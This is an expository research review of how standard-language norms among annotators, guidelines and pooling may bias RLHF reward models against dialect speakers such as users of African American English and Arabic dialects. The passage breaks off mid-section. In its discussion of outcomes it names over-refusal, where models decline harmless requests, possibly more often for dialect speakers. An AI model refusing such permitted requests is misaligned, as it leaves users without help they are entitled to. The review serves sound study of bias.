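# Standard-language annotators and the values that language models learn

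## How standard language can enter alignment data

In pre-training, a large language model learns to predict text from a very large amount of writing. Developers then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. This later stage, called alignment, uses a much smaller set of example answers and records of which answers people or other models judged better. Most of this material is in the standard varieties of a few languages, above all standard American English. Many users write in other varieties, such as African American English or Egyptian Arabic, or mix languages, such as Hindi and English. Researchers disagree about how much the alignment material itself causes models to serve these users worse, and how much the problem comes from other parts of the system.

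### Standard varieties, dialects and registers

Linguists use "variety" as a neutral word for any form of a language. A standard variety is the form that schools teach and that readers expect in official writing. A dialect, or vernacular, is a variety that belongs to a region or social group. It has its own rules but lacks the standard variety's official standing. African American English (AAE), which some researchers call African American Language or African American Vernacular English, is a dialect in this sense. Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) is the formal written Arabic that Arab countries share, and it differs from the dialects people speak at home.

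In *Suite for Ebony and Phonics*, the linguist John Rickford (1997) translates the African American English (AAE) sentence "He be runnin" as "He is usually running". The form *be* marks a habit, which standard English marks with an adverb. AAE expresses "He is running" as "He runnin", so "He be runnin" is not a failed attempt at that sentence. In Arabic, "I love reading a lot" is *ana uhibbu l-qira'ata kathiran* in Modern Standard Arabic and *ana bahebb el-'eraya awi* in Cairo. The Cairo version uses a different verb form, drops the case ending on "reading", and has a different word for "a lot".

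People who do not speak a dialect can misunderstand it as well as dislike its style. Rickford asked 25 white and 25 African American listeners whether the woman in the AAE sentence "She bin married", with stress on *bin*, was still married. She is, because stressed *bin* marks a state that began long ago and continues. Twenty-three of the African American listeners answered correctly, compared with 8 of the white listeners. The test is small and old, but it suggests that annotators who rate a text in an unfamiliar dialect may be judging a meaning its author did not intend.

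Calling one variety "standard" is a social ranking. The Linguistic Society of America's *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997) describes AAE as "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties" and rejects labels such as "broken English". Under AAE's rules, for example, speakers may drop the final consonant of *test* or *hand* but not of *pant*. The resolution also notes that people usually distinguish languages from dialects on social and political grounds. Swedish and Norwegian are called separate "languages" although their speakers generally understand each other, while speakers of some Chinese "dialects" cannot understand one another. The resolution still lists benefits of learning the standard variety.

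Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2024) argue in *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* that no real community speaks standard American English, and that it is an abstraction from norms associated with middle-class white men who held power. They use the sociolinguistic term "standard language ideology" for the false belief that such a variety is better or more complex than others. The gap between a variety's rank and its everyday use is especially clear in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), which has official standing in the Arab world but, as Abo Mokh, Adel and colleagues (2026) note in *A Parallel Multi-Dialect Arabic Dependency Treebank*, no native speakers.

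A dialect also differs from a register, the style a speaker chooses for an occasion, such as a job application or a text to a friend. Speakers of any variety move between registers. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026), a retrospective on twenty years of Arabic language technology, warns against treating Arabic dialects as informal registers of Modern Standard Arabic, because the dialects have their own sounds, vocabulary and word-building patterns. An annotator who mistakes a dialect for a casual register may mark down serious writing as unprofessional.

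Code-switching means moving between languages within a conversation or sentence, as in the Hindi-English "Kal office mein meeting hai, so please don't be late" ("There is a meeting at the office tomorrow, so..."). A language is low-resource if there is little digital text for training and testing models in it, even if millions of people speak it. Smith and colleagues cite an estimate that 88% of languages have "exceptionally limited resources" online, and they trace part of that scarcity to past decisions about which languages were worth digitising.

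### From judgements to a score

Alignment usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference tuning comes next. An annotator reads a prompt with two candidate answers and marks the better one, and many thousands of these records make up the preference data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use this data to train a reward model. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward model as one that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score as a proxy for a quality such as helpfulness or safety. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well.

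Most reward models rest on a formula that statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, derives it in two steps. Suppose that each answer has a hidden positive strength, and that a judge picks A over B with probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Now write each strength as e raised to a score r. The probability becomes the logistic function of the difference between the scores:

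P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores, and it is one half when the scores are equal. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. If annotators choose A with probability P, the fitted difference r(A) − r(B) is the natural logarithm of P / (1 − P).

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. An answer's implicit score is how much its log probability has increased relative to the starting model.

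A model can also serve as the annotator, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, where a model compares two answers against a written list of principles and picks the better one. Lambert estimates that a human preference judgement costs about a dollar or more, and one from a strong model less than a cent. He reports that machine-written answers have largely replaced human ones in supervised fine-tuning, but that leading companies still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage. As a rule of thumb, he describes human judgements as noisy with little bias and machine judgements as consistent but more biased. He also cites studies that found models rate their own answers above those of other models. If a judging model writes standard English by default, this bias could pass a preference for standard English to the next model without any new human annotators, though that would need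 to be tested.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical group of 100 annotators comparing two answers to the same question, 90 speak the standard variety and choose answer A 70% of the time, while 10 speak a dialect and choose A 20% of the time. Pooling the choices gives A a share of 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 20% = 65%. The reward model therefore learns to score A above B by about 0.62, the natural logarithm of 0.65 / 0.35. With 50 annotators from each group choosing at the same rates, A's share falls to 45% and the difference to about −0.20, so the model learns to score B above A.

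| Standard speakers | Dialect speakers | Pooled share choosing A | Learned score difference, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 65% | +0.62 |
| 60 | 40 | 50% | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 45% | −0.20 |

The learned preference reverses only when more than 40 in 100 annotators are dialect speakers. Adding a few dialect speakers to a pool of ninety annotators would therefore weaken the preference without reversing it.

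This calculation assumes that standard speakers and dialect speakers prefer different answers. If both groups had chosen A 65% of the time, the mix of annotators would not have affected the result. An unbalanced pool of annotators therefore does not prove that the model is skewed. To apply the calculation to a real system, researchers would first have to show on which kinds of question the two groups judge the same answers differently.

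The pooled 65% share also doesn't show whether two groups disagree sharply or a hundred people all lean mildly towards A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports, as a mathematical result, that when annotators differ, no finite amount of pairwise data can identify the underlying mix of preferences, and researchers need rankings of three or more answers. In this example, recording each annotator's group would be a simpler way to reveal the split.

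The choices also don't show how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe an invented college-advice chatbot whose users come mostly from high-income families. Most users prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and harms poorer students a great deal. The same could happen with language. Suppose that A is worth one unit more than B to each of 90 standard speakers, that B is worth 20 units more than A to each of 10 dialect speakers, and that everyone votes for the option they value more. A wins the vote 90 to 10, so the reward model ranks it higher, even though B has the greater total benefit, by 200 units to 90.

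Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a more general result about "hidden context", their term for anything that influences a judgement but never reaches the reward model, such as an annotator's identity. Under hidden context, if every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes that the fitted scores converge on this ranking even with infinitely many comparisons, and that it can differ from a ranking by average benefit, so collecting more data does not remove the problem. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), DPO does not solve this either, because it replaces the explicit score with an implicit one and brings no "theory of whose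 preferences count".

### Four points of entry

The example varies only who is in the annotator pool. In practice, standard language can enter alignment data through which annotators are hired, the language of the texts they judge, the instructions they follow and how their disagreements are combined. A change to one of these may not correct the others.

Critics most often name hiring as the point where standard language enters alignment data. Mire and colleagues observe that outsiders know little about who annotates most preference datasets, so people guess. In one well-known case from 2024, a *Guardian* article and a widely read LinkedIn post attributed ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve" to annotators in Nigeria. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, checked a large corpus of online news and found "delve into" most frequent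 in several Asian varieties of English, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, not in Nigerian or Ghanaian English. This weakens the story but does not refute it, because word counts from news sites do not show which answers annotators wrote or rewarded. The finding is still a good reason not to infer an annotator's origin from a model's vocabulary.

The texts that annotators compare also limit what their choices can record. Suppose a company hires only AAE speakers but shows them pairs in which both answers are in standard English. Their choices may record their opinions on politics, manners or medical advice, but cannot record a preference for answers in AAE, because they were never shown any. If the prompts are in standard English too, the reward model gets no examples of how to treat a question in AAE and has to extrapolate.

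Annotation instructions can also favour standard language. Ugwuanyi argues that companies typically tell annotators to prize correctness, accuracy and consistency, and that these criteria promote standard English. A dialect speaker who follows them may mark down their own variety. The argument is theoretical and does not establish how often instructions mention grammar. Still, "correct" has no clear meaning for a variety without official spelling. The guidelines for *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025), a test set in Arabic dialects, instructed translators to spell dialect words as they normally would, since "there is no single standardized spelling" for them. An annotator told to penalise misspellings could check such a text only against Modern Standard Arabic.

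Who controls the instructions matters as much as how they are worded. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that annotators do the labelling, but project managers and clients often decide which values take priority. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional annotators follow their instructions or their own values. If they mostly follow instructions, a more varied workforce with the same instructions would produce much the same data.

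The last step is pooling. The invented example showed how it can affect a minority, but left out some of the choices developers make. Annotators often mark how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight steps, yet Lambert notes that developers have reduced even the eight-step ratings to a win or loss before training. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, so that disagreement stays visible. They tried this on a dataset in which some annotators had looked for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and their method detected the conflict without access to the instructions. It might also detect a split between speakers of different language varieties, but they did not test for one.

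### What might change, and what else might explain it

"Worse treatment" can mean at least four outcomes, and evidence of one is not evidence of the others. A model may express opinions closer to those of standard speakers, for example on a contested social question. It may serve dialect speakers less well, with more misunderstandings and wrong answers. It may judge the speakers, for instance by rating the author of an AAE text as less intelligent or less employable than the author of the same message in standard English. It may also differ in its refusals, either by declining harmless requests, which is called over-refusal, or by answering harmful ones. Researchers report the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer as the unsafe response rate. Some replies are deflections, which are off-target or incoherent and neither refuse nor comply.

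Researchers use paired texts, two versions of one message in different varieties, to isolate the effect of linguistic form on any of these outcomes. Such pairs can show that a model reacts to the variety, but not how it came to do so.

The causal claim is that the dominance of standard-language speakers, texts and norms in alignment data makes a model treat dialect speakers worse than it would have if aligned on more varied data. A direct test would start from one pre-trained model, change only the alignment data and compare the results. A gap between AAE and standard English in a finished product does not establish the claim, because several other parts of the system can produce the same gap.

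Pre-training is the most obvious alternative explanation for a model's preference for standard language. Smith and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of online content is in English, a language that 17% of people speak. They also cite evidence that filtering web pages with lists of forbidden words disproportionately removes non-standard English. A model could absorb the habits and prejudices of the remaining text before any annotator sees its answers. Reward models, where researchers would naturally look for annotators' preferences, have the same problem. As Lambert explains, developers usually build a reward model by adding a small scoring layer to an existing language model. A low score for African American English (AAE) may therefore come from the annotators' choices or from the original language model, and researchers need to compare the reward model with the original to tell which.

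A model that understands a dialect poorly can appear prejudiced against its speakers. Smith and colleagues report earlier findings that GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 predict AAE text less accurately than standard English, which suggests that they process it less well. In Arabic, Abo Mokh and colleagues note that the written verb form *nktb* means "we write" in MSA and in Beirut, Cairo and Doha, but "I write" in Tunis and Rabat. A model that reads a Moroccan message by the rules of MSA will therefore mistake who is doing what, even without any prejudice against Moroccans. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* describes such errors as different in kind from ordinary ones, since the model meets constructions that do not exist in MSA. Comprehension problems often stem from limited pre-training data. If they cause the gap between a model's treatment of dialect and standard language, that gap should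 shrink on texts that the model can paraphrase correctly, whereas a gap caused by prejudice should remain.

Separate safety filters complicate any study of refusals. Many services use a second, smaller model to screen messages going into or out of the main one, and Smith and colleagues note that automatic detectors more often wrongly flag Black users' tweets as hateful. When such a filter blocks a message, the user sees a refusal that the main model never produced. Human annotators may still influence these refusals, since people label the examples that the filters learn from, but changing the preference data would not fix the filter. Researchers can rule out the filter by running a model with downloadable weights on their own machines, but they often cannot tell which component of a company's hosted chatbot refused.

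## Who the annotators are and how their identity affects their judgements

In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic published surveys of the people who had annotated data for their early models. The surveys covered ethnicity, age and education, but not which variety of English the annotators spoke. Evidence that annotators' backgrounds change their judgements comes mainly from separate experiments. In those on dialect, people labelled offensive tweets, which is a different task from comparing a chatbot's answers.

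### The annotators behind early chatbots

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the model that preceded ChatGPT, through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and 89% had a university degree. However, 22% of this group is only about four people, and the half of the team that did not reply may have been different.

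OpenAI chose these contractors with a screening test in which candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers by quality and wrote replies to delicate requests. The rough cut-offs were 75% agreement with the researchers' own flags and rankings, and a grade of 6 out of 7 from the researchers for the replies. For legal reasons the researchers could not hire by demographic group, so they asked candidates which cultural groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognise. Contractors, wherever they lived, were therefore hired partly because they agreed with OpenAI's researchers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model reflects the researchers' preferences as well as the annotators', because the researchers wrote the instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room.

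More than 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English. OpenAI told annotators to skip requests whose purpose was very unclear, and a request in an unfamiliar dialect could easily look unclear. If annotators skipped such requests, the reward model would have learned nothing from them. To save money, OpenAI also assigned most comparisons to only one contractor each, so nobody could outvote a contractor who misread a text.

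Anthropic's early annotators were mostly based in the United States. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) recruited highly rated US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and later added others from Upwork. They had also tried Mechanical Turk's general and international workers. Spot checks suggested that these workers' data was considerably worse, but the researchers did not study the difference systematically.

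About 20 people produced some 80% of Anthropic's early data. The researchers picked "select" workers from the most prolific, mainly for how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge answers well. This criterion could favour people who write polished standard English, depending on what the researchers regarded as good writing. In the wider pool, 94 of the 115 workers surveyed were white and 10 were Black. Among 28 select workers, 19 were white and one was Black. Race is only a rough guide to who speaks African American English (AAE), but with so few Black workers, there were probably very few AAE speakers.

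Anthropic mostly let workers decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful, but it sent select workers ideas for tasks. One was to have the model turn a Reddit post into something closer to a polished New York Times article. This is a reasonable request about register, but comparisons of this kind teach a reward model that edited newspaper prose is an improvement. The workers and Anthropic's researchers agreed on the better answer only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

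Other surveys from this period also found annotator pools that differed from the public. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) surveyed 21 annotators and described them as more likely to be white and American, although 30% were Filipino. *LaMDA* (2022), Google's paper on an early chatbot, warned that its annotators might not reflect the chatbot's users. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic hired 324 US-based workers to provoke harmful answers from its models, and about 50 of them wrote roughly 80% of the attacks. A demographic table counts each worker once, regardless of how much they contributed, so it can describe the data poorly.

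All of these surveys describe models that their developers have long since replaced. Information about more recent annotators is harder to find, and companies that regard their preference data as a competitive advantage have little reason to publish it. Academic researchers sometimes do not collect the information at all. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) reports in its publication checklist that the researchers did not ask annotators about their demographics. It instead cites a 2018 estimate that 75% of all Mechanical Turk workers were in the United States and 16% in India. Site-wide figures may not describe the few people who did most of one project's work.

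### What nationality leaves out

A Filipino or Bangladeshi annotator does not necessarily bring Philippine or Bangladeshi English into the data. Annotators who passed a writing test and follow a company's instructions may apply a standard that differs from the English they speak at home. The label "American" also covers both speakers of AAE and people who have heard little of it.

Some tasks require the standard variety. Ouyang and colleagues list sample requests that resemble those users sent to GPT-3, InstructGPT's predecessor. One asks the model to turn sentences such as "She no go to sleep" into "Standard American English". An annotator who judged answers to this request would have to enforce the standard, whatever variety they spoke.

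Even a survey that asks annotators for their native language may not capture dialect. *Beemo* (2024), a benchmark of machine-written texts edited by experts, includes a survey of 17 annotators. About 41% were South African, Kenyan, Indian or Malaysian. In the group, 75% gave English as their native language and the other 25% gave several languages including English. The answer "English" does not distinguish Kenyan English from British English, or a standard variety from a dialect.

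| Group | People surveyed | Nationality or ethnicity | University degree | Language question in the published table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT annotators | 19 | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American | 89% | None |
| Anthropic's wider pool | 115 | 82% white, 9% Black | 64% | None |
| Anthropic's select workers | 28 | 68% white, 4% Black | 71% | None |
| Beemo annotators | 17 | 17.5% each American, British, Canadian and South African | All | Native language |

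To find out how dialect speakers influence preference data, researchers would need to ask annotators which varieties they speak, which they can read comfortably and which they write. The answers can differ, since many people who speak a dialect at home write only the standard variety, and some annotators may understand a dialect well without speaking it.

### PRISM: 75 countries, one language

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) draws on a much larger and more varied group of 1,500 people, born in 75 countries and recruited through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Each participant completed a survey about their background and values and then held about six conversations with chatbots. In the first round of each conversation, up to four of the study's 21 models replied, and the participant rated each reply on a slider that recorded a score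 from 1 to 100. Every rating is linked to that participant's profile. The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes a good answer, so the ratings should reflect the participants' own judgement more than a company's policy.

PRISM is much less linguistically diverse than its number of countries suggests. Kirk and colleagues wrote the instructions in English and admitted only fluent English speakers, and 99% of the text is in English. They think participants probably used several forms of English, but don't know which. Participants also skew white, Western and educated, and the regional labels can mislead because 94% of the Middle East group comes from Israel.

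*PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up two years later that tests models tuned to individual users, brought back 530 of the original participants. As a group they are somewhat older, with 18% aged 55 to 64 compared with 13% in the first study, and still mostly white and university-educated. PRISM-X therefore adds information about the same population, but no new languages or countries.

In PRISM, the ranking of models depended on whose ratings the researchers counted. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, a version of Meta's Llama fell seven places in Asia, and a model from the French company Mistral rose seven places in Africa. Some of this may be chance, because when Kirk and colleagues drew random groups of 100 participants, the rankings of the leading models varied a great deal between groups.

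Kirk and colleagues then tested what happens when one group chooses a model for everybody. They drew groups from the British and American participants, let each group pick the model it rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited other people. Small groups were more likely to pick a model that suited others badly. The models chosen by groups of 100 white participants appeared to suit the whole population better than those chosen by representative groups of 100, but they suited non-white participants worse. The average can therefore rise while a minority is served worse, as in the invented example of the college-advice chatbot. No model could have pleased everyone, since even the most popular one among the Americans received the top rating in only 45% of the first rounds in which it appeared.

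This experiment shows that the choice of annotators can matter, but its participants chose between finished models. If a developer trained a new model on each group's ratings, the differences could be larger or smaller.

Participants in the PRISM survey rated how important various qualities were in a chatbot. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness received average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100, with little variation, while reflecting the participant's values averaged 54, with a wide spread. But two people who both want fluent answers may disagree about whether a sentence in Nigerian English or AAE is fluent, and this disagreement would be missed if they were asked only about "fluency".

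### An audit of the values in Anthropic's data

Researchers can also study the preference data directly, without knowing who produced it. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) examined the comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected for Anthropic and later released. Five researchers, whose nationalities included Indian, Nigerian, Pakistani and American, sorted 6,501 texts into seven categories of human value. They agreed closely on a trial set of 200 texts, scoring 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. The team then trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to the whole dataset of about 339,000 texts. People checked 500 of the classifier's answers and found that 84% were correct.

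Of the hand-labelled texts, 37% fell under "information seeking", 31% under "wisdom and knowledge", and only 3% under "justice and human and animal rights". Obi and colleagues conclude that the data overrepresents practical information and underrepresents social and civic values, and worry that models trained on it will handle ethical questions poorly.

However, the audit provides little evidence of what annotators preferred, because its categories mainly capture what a conversation is about. A question about where to get a flu vaccine counts as information seeking, and one about losing ten pounds counts as well-being. A low share for justice means that few conversations raised it, not that annotators rejected just answers.

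If annotators had favoured particular values, the answers they chose should differ from the ones they rejected. According to the classifier, the two sets are almost identical:

| Category | Chosen texts | Rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% |
| Justice and rights | 1.76% | 1.76% |

The shares are probably near-identical partly for technical reasons. The chosen and rejected versions of a conversation differ only in the last reply. The classifier also read at most 128 tokens (words or parts of words) of each text, so in a long conversation it may never have reached that reply. The similar shares are thus weak evidence that annotators had no preference between values. They do show that most of what this audit found comes from the choice of topics, which was made by the people who wrote the prompts. To look for an effect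 of language, an auditor would have to compare the two answers in each pair, for example by checking how often annotators chose the one in more standard language.

### How annotators label African American English

The best-known evidence that annotators mistreat dialect comes from research on toxic language. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) summarise it in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, a study of automated moderation. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that in widely used hate-speech datasets, tweets with features of AAE were more likely to be labelled toxic. Classifiers trained on these datasets learned the pattern and labelled tweets in AAE, and tweets by people who identified themselves as African American, as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets.

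That correlation alone does not show that annotators were biased. The AAE tweets in a dataset might differ in content from the rest, for instance because of how researchers collected them. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that told some annotators the likely dialect of a tweet, and those annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive. Since the tweets were the same, at least some of the offensive labels came from how annotators read them.

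This effect has two plausible explanations. Annotators may have misunderstood the tweets at first, for example by taking a friendly use of a word for an insult, and reconsidered once they knew the dialect. Or they may have understood the tweets all along and become more careful about appearing prejudiced. Either way, the result matters for preference data, because people who compare a chatbot's answers usually see a prompt without any information about its writer, like Sap's uninformed annotators. We don't know whether the same hint would change which answer they prefer.

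Sabadin and colleagues also describe a study by Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), who trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets. All five classified AAE tweets as abusive substantially more often than standard English ones. This shows that the pattern is common in such data, but a classifier's errors can come from its sample of tweets as well as from its labels, so only the experiment with dialect hints isolates the annotators' contribution.

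In a second study, in 2022, Sap and colleagues examined which annotators give these labels. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs called anti-Black language toxic less often and AAE toxic more often. A safety model trained on such labels would miss some attacks on Black people and wrongly flag some of their ordinary speech.

The study is correlational, so something associated with racist beliefs, such as having little contact with AAE speakers, could explain some of the difference in labels. Still, it suggests that hiring by demographic quota would be an imprecise remedy, because two annotators of the same race, age and nationality can hold very different beliefs. The surveys of OpenAI's and Anthropic's workers did not measure beliefs. Ouyang and colleagues suggest another approach, which is to give more weight to annotators from a minority group when the text affects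 that group.

These experiments show a bias in labels for short tweets, and in small classifiers trained directly on those labels. The effect could be weaker or stronger in a chatbot, because its developers train it on comparisons between answers, where the offensiveness of the user's dialect may not come up, and because it starts with far more knowledge of language from pre-training. To find out how annotators' identity affects a chatbot, researchers would need to tune models on different groups' ratings and compare the results.

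### How often annotators disagree, and about what

Annotators of ordinary preference data also disagree often, mostly for reasons that seem to have little to do with dialect. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the individual judgements behind two datasets that had previously been published only in pooled form. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored the answers in each of 12,000 pairs. Annotators preferred different answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where everyone had at most a slight preference. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other.

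To find out why, Zhang and colleagues read samples of the divided pairs and assigned causes. A pair could have several.

| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
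| Errors that some annotators missed or minded less | 14% | 24% |
| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Most of these disagreements look like reasonable differences in taste, such as one person wanting a full explanation of Schrödinger's cat and another wanting a short one. But the researchers inferred the causes from the texts without asking the annotators, and they agreed with one another only moderately when they assigned causes independently. A preference that they attributed to format or taste could have come from something else, such as one annotator finding an answer's English stiff or foreign.

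Zhang and colleagues do not include dialect in their list of ten causes, and their taxonomy does not compare annotators by background. The nearest example is a prompt in playful spelling, "!! Three x 9 minus s3v3n EQ-uals ??". One answer was that the expression was impossible to evaluate, and the other was an interpretation of it. Odd spelling is not a dialect, but the example shows how non-standard text can lead to a refusal and how annotators can differ over whether the model should have attempted an answer.

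The researchers attributed a substantial part of the disagreement in MultiPref, but almost none in the HelpSteer2 sample, to whether and how a model should refuse. A dataset with few sensitive requests contains few opinions about them, however varied its annotators are, so a model's refusals depend partly on which prompts its developers include.

Developers often remove this disagreement before training. The public version of HelpSteer2 originally left out the examples on which annotators disagreed most. If speakers of two language varieties regularly disagreed about the same kind of answer, this filtering would remove many of the examples that could reveal the pattern.

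When pairs that annotators disagreed on remain in the data, a typical reward model treats them much like pairs they agreed on. Zhang and colleagues trained one on pooled HelpSteer2 scores, which run from 1 to 5, and measured the gap between its scores for the two answers in new pairs. The average gap was 1.57 points where annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 points where most called it a tie. Where annotators strongly preferred opposite answers, the gap was 1.34 points, closer to the figure for agreement than to the figure for a tie. Training on every individual judgement did not fix the problem. They had more success with a reward model that predicts a range of scores, similar to the one Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed.

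### Whether the recorded choices are opinions at all

All of this assumes that annotators have preferences to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper on the foundations of RLHF, that they often don't. They draw on sixty years of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, and answered differently when asked again months later. Other work they cite shows that people form preferences on the spot, so that a "90% survival rate" attracts more support than a "10% mortality rate". If preference data contains many such responses, a difference between two groups of annotators may be partly noise, and recruiting more dialect speakers would not necessarily capture what they value.

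They looked for such responses in PRISM, where some participants had rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once. They found 44 cases in which a person's scores for identical text differed by at least 15 points. One participant gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. They classed 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", where the person probably had no real preference, and 14 as preferences formed on the spot, including conflicting scores for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They attributed four to mistakes or confusion and classed only one as a genuine opinion that had not yet settled.

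The 44 cases are a selection of inconsistent ratings, so they do not show that most ratings in PRISM are meaningless. PRISM's method may also exaggerate the inconsistency, because participants moved a slider without seeing the number. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings are noisier than a choice between two answers. Someone who cannot decide whether a greeting deserves 50 or 100 may still reliably prefer it to a rude one.

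Ghafouri and colleagues analysed PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were on a scale from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two requests with nearly the same meaning but different wording, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. One annotator gave 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it. The less consistent half of the annotators rated requests as less harmful than the more consistent half did, by 13 points on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests.

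This is a large effect for anyone who trains a safety model, but it needs careful interpretation. The annotators rated how harmful requests were, whereas preference tuning uses comparisons between answers, which may be more stable. Dropping annotators at random would also change some close verdicts. The link between inconsistency and leniency may come partly from the scale, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators in this way produces a better reward model.

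The objection is also weaker against the research on AAE than against preference data in general. Random answers would not produce the pattern that Sap and colleagues found, in which annotators' beliefs predicted their labels. Annotators can be consistent and still be prejudiced or mistaken. The listeners who misunderstood Rickford's "She bin married", for instance, could have given the same wrong answer every time and passed any check for stability. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that repeating questions cannot detect annotators who consistently apply different meanings of a word such as "helpful", and they recommend interviews and statistical comparisons between groups.

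### How much identity explains

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits predicted which annotators were inconsistent. These traits explained little or none of the variation, although small effects remain possible. A developer therefore could not identify inconsistent annotators from their demographics, and the result does not support the idea that any one group's judgements are mostly noise. However, this result is only about how consistent people's ratings are, so it does not show how much identity affects the ratings themselves.

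PRISM offers some indirect evidence on that second question. Kirk and colleagues tested whether gender, age, ethnicity, religion and birthplace predicted the topics that people raised with a chatbot. Of the relationships they tested, 11% were statistically significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. Identity therefore had some effect on what people asked, though most topics attracted a mixed group. People of different backgrounds who asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, still preferred different answers. In a separate analysis, reply length, formatting, refusals and disclaimers together explained only 6% of the variation in scores. Language variety could account for some of the rest, but so could many other things.

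Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict the choices of annotators they weren't trained on. They split the InstructGPT annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the new annotators' choices, compared with 72.4% for the annotators they had learned from. Differences between individual annotators therefore had only a small effect within this team. But everyone on the team had passed the same screening test and followed the same instructions, and the researchers did not group them by language, so the result doesn't show whether the models would have predicted AAE speakers' choices equally well.

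## Tests of reward models on standard English and African American English

In RLHF, annotators' choices influence the language model through the reward model, so researchers have tested reward models for bias against dialect. They usually compare the scores a reward model gives to two texts with the same meaning, one in standard English and one in African American English (AAE).

Researchers can use such pairs to measure a reward model's accuracy, by checking whether it still ranks a good answer above a bad one when both are in AAE. They can also test whether it prefers one dialect, by comparing its scores for the same answer in standard English and in AAE. Suppose a reward model gives a good answer in standard English 5 points and a bad one 2, and deducts 2 points from anything in AAE. The AAE versions then score 3 and 0, so the good answer still ranks higher and accuracy doesn't change.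 But the good answer scores 2 points lower in AAE than in standard English, and a language model trained on these scores would learn to avoid AAE.

### Translating a benchmark into AAE

Mire and colleagues made both comparisons with 17 publicly available reward models of about 2 to 20 billion parameters. They call the standard variety White Mainstream English. They started from RewardBench, a benchmark in which each item has a prompt, a "chosen" answer that a good reward model should score higher, and a "rejected" one. People picked the better answer for some items, while for others the chosen answer came from a strong language model and the rejected one from a weaker model. The researchers removed items that contained code, because translating code would break it, and this left 1,843 of the 2,985 items.

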